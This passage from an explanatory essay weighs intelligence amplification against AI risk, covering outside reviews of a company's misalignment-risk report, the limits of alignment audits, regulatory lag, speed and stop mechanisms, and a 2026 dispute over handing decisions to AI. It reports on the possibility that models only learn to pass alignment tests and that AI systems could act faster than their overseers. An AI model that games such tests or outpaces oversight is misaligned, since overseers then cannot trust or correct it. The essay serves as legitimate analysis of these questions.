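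They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Enhanced researchers who sped up capability research would make that happen sooner. The review was fairly brief, however, and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions.

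### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can hardly restrain a company without knowing what it is building. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act on their own. In a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but METR kept the right to tell readers whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

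Full access might not be enough either. An accountant can audit a company because there are agreed rules for what counts as a profit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no comparable rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

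Companies also influence the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. He also criticised a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress, which he thought would override important state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

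Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility but agreed that the company could have handled the bill better. He listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for a California AI law when regulation was unpopular. He also welcomed the criticism and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. Even if Amodei's record is as good as he believes, a promise is weaker than a law if the company can withdraw it when competition gets tougher.

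### Researchers who outpace their regulators

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists possible harms from amplification, including several about regulation, though Benson-Tilsen doubts some of the list. He expects amplification to speed up AI research more than the work of restraining it. New laws depend less on brilliant ideas than on patient explanation and on politicians having time to understand the danger and negotiate. Most people now alive would gain little or no intelligence, so they would do all this at today's speed. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law while companies produce a new generation of models every six months, the law arrives four generations late, or eight if abler researchers double the pace of development.

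He also thinks that regulation could fail rather suddenly, as it sometimes does with tax evasion and pirated films. If inspectors had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 dangerous projects, they would have an 82 per cent chance of stopping them all. If cleverer researchers hid their work better and the chance per project fell to 90 per cent, the chance of stopping all 20 would fall to 12 per cent.

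Red research needs huge data centres, which inspectors can find by their chips, heat and electricity use. Inspectors would struggle to find Blue research because it can be done without such data centres. Intelligence amplification might therefore help most with the research that is hardest to regulate.

Institutions adapted to people of today's ability might also fail to understand enhanced people. Teachers and officials might not know how to persuade or support them, or how to tell when they were lying or mistaken. A conflict over amplification could distract governments from AI, and people without enhancement might stop caring about a future they no longer expected to influence.

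People already control experts who understand far more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can ask for a second opinion, sue for negligence and look up how many of the surgeon's patients died. She doesn't need to be as clever as the surgeon to do this, but she does need other experts who will speak honestly and results that ordinary people can recognise. A dangerous AI project might lack both, since very few people might understand it and its first bad result could be irreversible.

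### A close-knit early group

*HIA and X-risk part 2* raises a worry about the first large group of greatly enhanced people. They might spend their time with one another and come to share the same mistakes. Many might go into AI research together, perhaps because AI companies recruited them, and then persuade everyone else to let them continue. The public might trust them too much because they were obviously clever.

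Shared mistakes can be harmful even among excellent advisers. Suppose each of five experts has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging whether a system is safe. A majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but 20 per cent of the time if they always reach the same judgment. In the second case the vote will also be unanimous, which will make a wrong answer look more convincing.

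Embryo selection as it is now seems unlikely to produce such a group. The children will grow up in different families and countries, and nobody could pick out a person who had gained seven IQ points. A few hundred children who had each gained 50 points would be much easier to identify. They might also have good reasons to stick together, especially if other people resented them.

### Giving the majority the same advantage

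Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues for making amplification widely available. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and societies usually work by letting a strong moral majority restrain the few who ignore it. Those few can use a powerful technology to escape restraint if only they have it, but giving it to everybody also makes the majority better at restraining them, and perhaps at deciding what to restrain.

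Free access is a reasonable answer in the long run but a weak one for the first few decades. In the United States, births each year equal about 1 per cent of the population. If one birth in ten involved strong amplification, fewer than 2 per cent of people of voting age would be enhanced after 30 years. Even if every birth did, the share would be only about one in six. Free access couldn't give the existing majority the advantage, because this kind of amplification has to happen before birth.

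The majority could still employ enhanced people. A regulator might need only a few hundred inspectors as able as the researchers they supervised. But the government would have to compete for them with companies that have offered a single researcher $250 million. The enhanced group's small size would limit it as well. With 2 per cent of the vote, its members could win elections only by persuading other people, unless something like advanced AI let them do without everyone else.

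### Differences in speed

Enhanced people wouldn't think much faster than others, but the AI systems they built or used might. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* explains why speed matters so much for control. An empire can't hold a province that can fortify itself before the capital hears of the revolt and sends an army. Similarly, a regulator that reacts more slowly than a system changes will always be responding to an earlier version of the system. Hutter's outside observers, who fall further behind a sped-up society, are an extreme case.

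Stock markets are an example of how speed can exclude slower participants. Automated trading had delays of about a second around 2000, and by 2010 some trades took less than ten milliseconds. Sandberg cites claims that being one millisecond faster could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Human traders can't compete at that speed, and neither can firms that can't afford the equipment. Speed can also isolate slower people more subtly, because the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with one another.

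The fastest decision isn't always a good one. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. Traders who stopped to check whether a new war had started would have been too late. Faster computers wouldn't have helped, because the traders needed information about the world, and faster computing doesn't make that information arrive sooner. An AI that decides in a millisecond may be deciding before the relevant facts are available.

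Governments can deliberately slow things down, much as a stock exchange can delay every order slightly or halt trading when prices move too far. But Sandberg warns that an automatic halt responds only to the events its designers described in advance, and may give people a false sense of security about the rest. OpenAI's 35-second stop has a similar weakness, because it helps only after someone or something has noticed a problem. Even then, software can do a lot in 35 seconds. If each of 1,000 copies of a model wrote 100 tokens a second, together they would produce about 2.6 million words before they stopped.

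Faster tools can also strengthen control, just as a boat is easier to steer when its rudder responds quickly. Governments could use fast AI to supervise fast AI, though they would then need to trust the supervising AI. They could use it to watch their citizens as well, and Sandberg thinks state surveillance has already grown much faster than the institutions meant to oversee it.

### Whether enhanced people would keep human values

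The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees enhanced people as a possible way around a circular problem. Many companies hope AI will do the research needed to make later AI safe. But they would first have to make the AI researcher trustworthy, which requires partly solving the problem it is meant to work on. Enhanced people might do better safety research than anyone alive today and still have human values by default, because they would start out as people. One of his examples is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain.

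The argument is fairly strong for embryo selection, because a selected child has an ordinary human brain and grows up with parents and friends. A language model learns from human writing, but it has no childhood, and developers then train it to earn high scores, so it may talk like a decent person without having a decent person's motives.

However, human values aren't necessarily good, as human dictators have shown. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a reason to trust enhanced people more than an unfamiliar AI, but it offers little reassurance to people who worry about being ruled by an enhanced minority. Carlsmith also accepts that anyone who thinks even a trustworthy AI doing research couldn't solve the alignment problem needs to explain why enhanced people would do better.

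Another objection is that values might drift as people change. Someone who edits her own brain might come to care about different things, and the edited person would judge whether the change was an improvement. Sandberg suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", an amount of change they can absorb without losing what matters about them. A transformation may exceed this budget if it is sudden but not if it is spread over years. Faster thinking uses up the budget sooner, because more change fits into each year.

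The risks from small enhancements can still accumulate. If each enhancement had a 5 per cent chance of damaging something important in a person's values, ten in a row would have about a 40 per cent chance. This matters most for plans in which people keep enhancing themselves indefinitely and become more and more artificial. After enough rounds, their human origins might be a poor guide to what they want. Accumulated risk matters much less for a single round of embryo selection, which would probably affect a child's values less than the choice of school would.

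Some drift in values is welcome, and most people today are glad that they don't share their ancestors' views on slavery. A rule against any change in values would have preserved those views, but without any rule, people can only hope that each change is for the better. One cautious approach would be to have unenhanced people judge the results of each step before anyone went further. This would work as long as the judges could understand what they were judging.

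### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

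*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

None of the three executives defended letting AI rule, so their stated goals differ less than the headlines suggest. Their companies all sell AI that takes over decisions from people, and customers will buy more of it as it improves. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, but less clear when an AI recommends which prisoners to release or which patients should receive a liver. An official might sign every recommendation but have time to examine only one in a hundred.

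Keeping a person in charge can also become a formality. Sandberg observes that as drones get faster, the human pilot becomes the slowest part of the system. The pilot needs time to act responsibly but gets blamed for both poor performance and questionable strikes. Managers in other fields would feel the same pressure to let the machine proceed, even if nobody had decided that it should be in charge.

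Much then depends on whether people could take back the decisions they had handed to AI. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can return to timers within a day, but a tax office that has left every appeal to AI for 20 years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to judge one.
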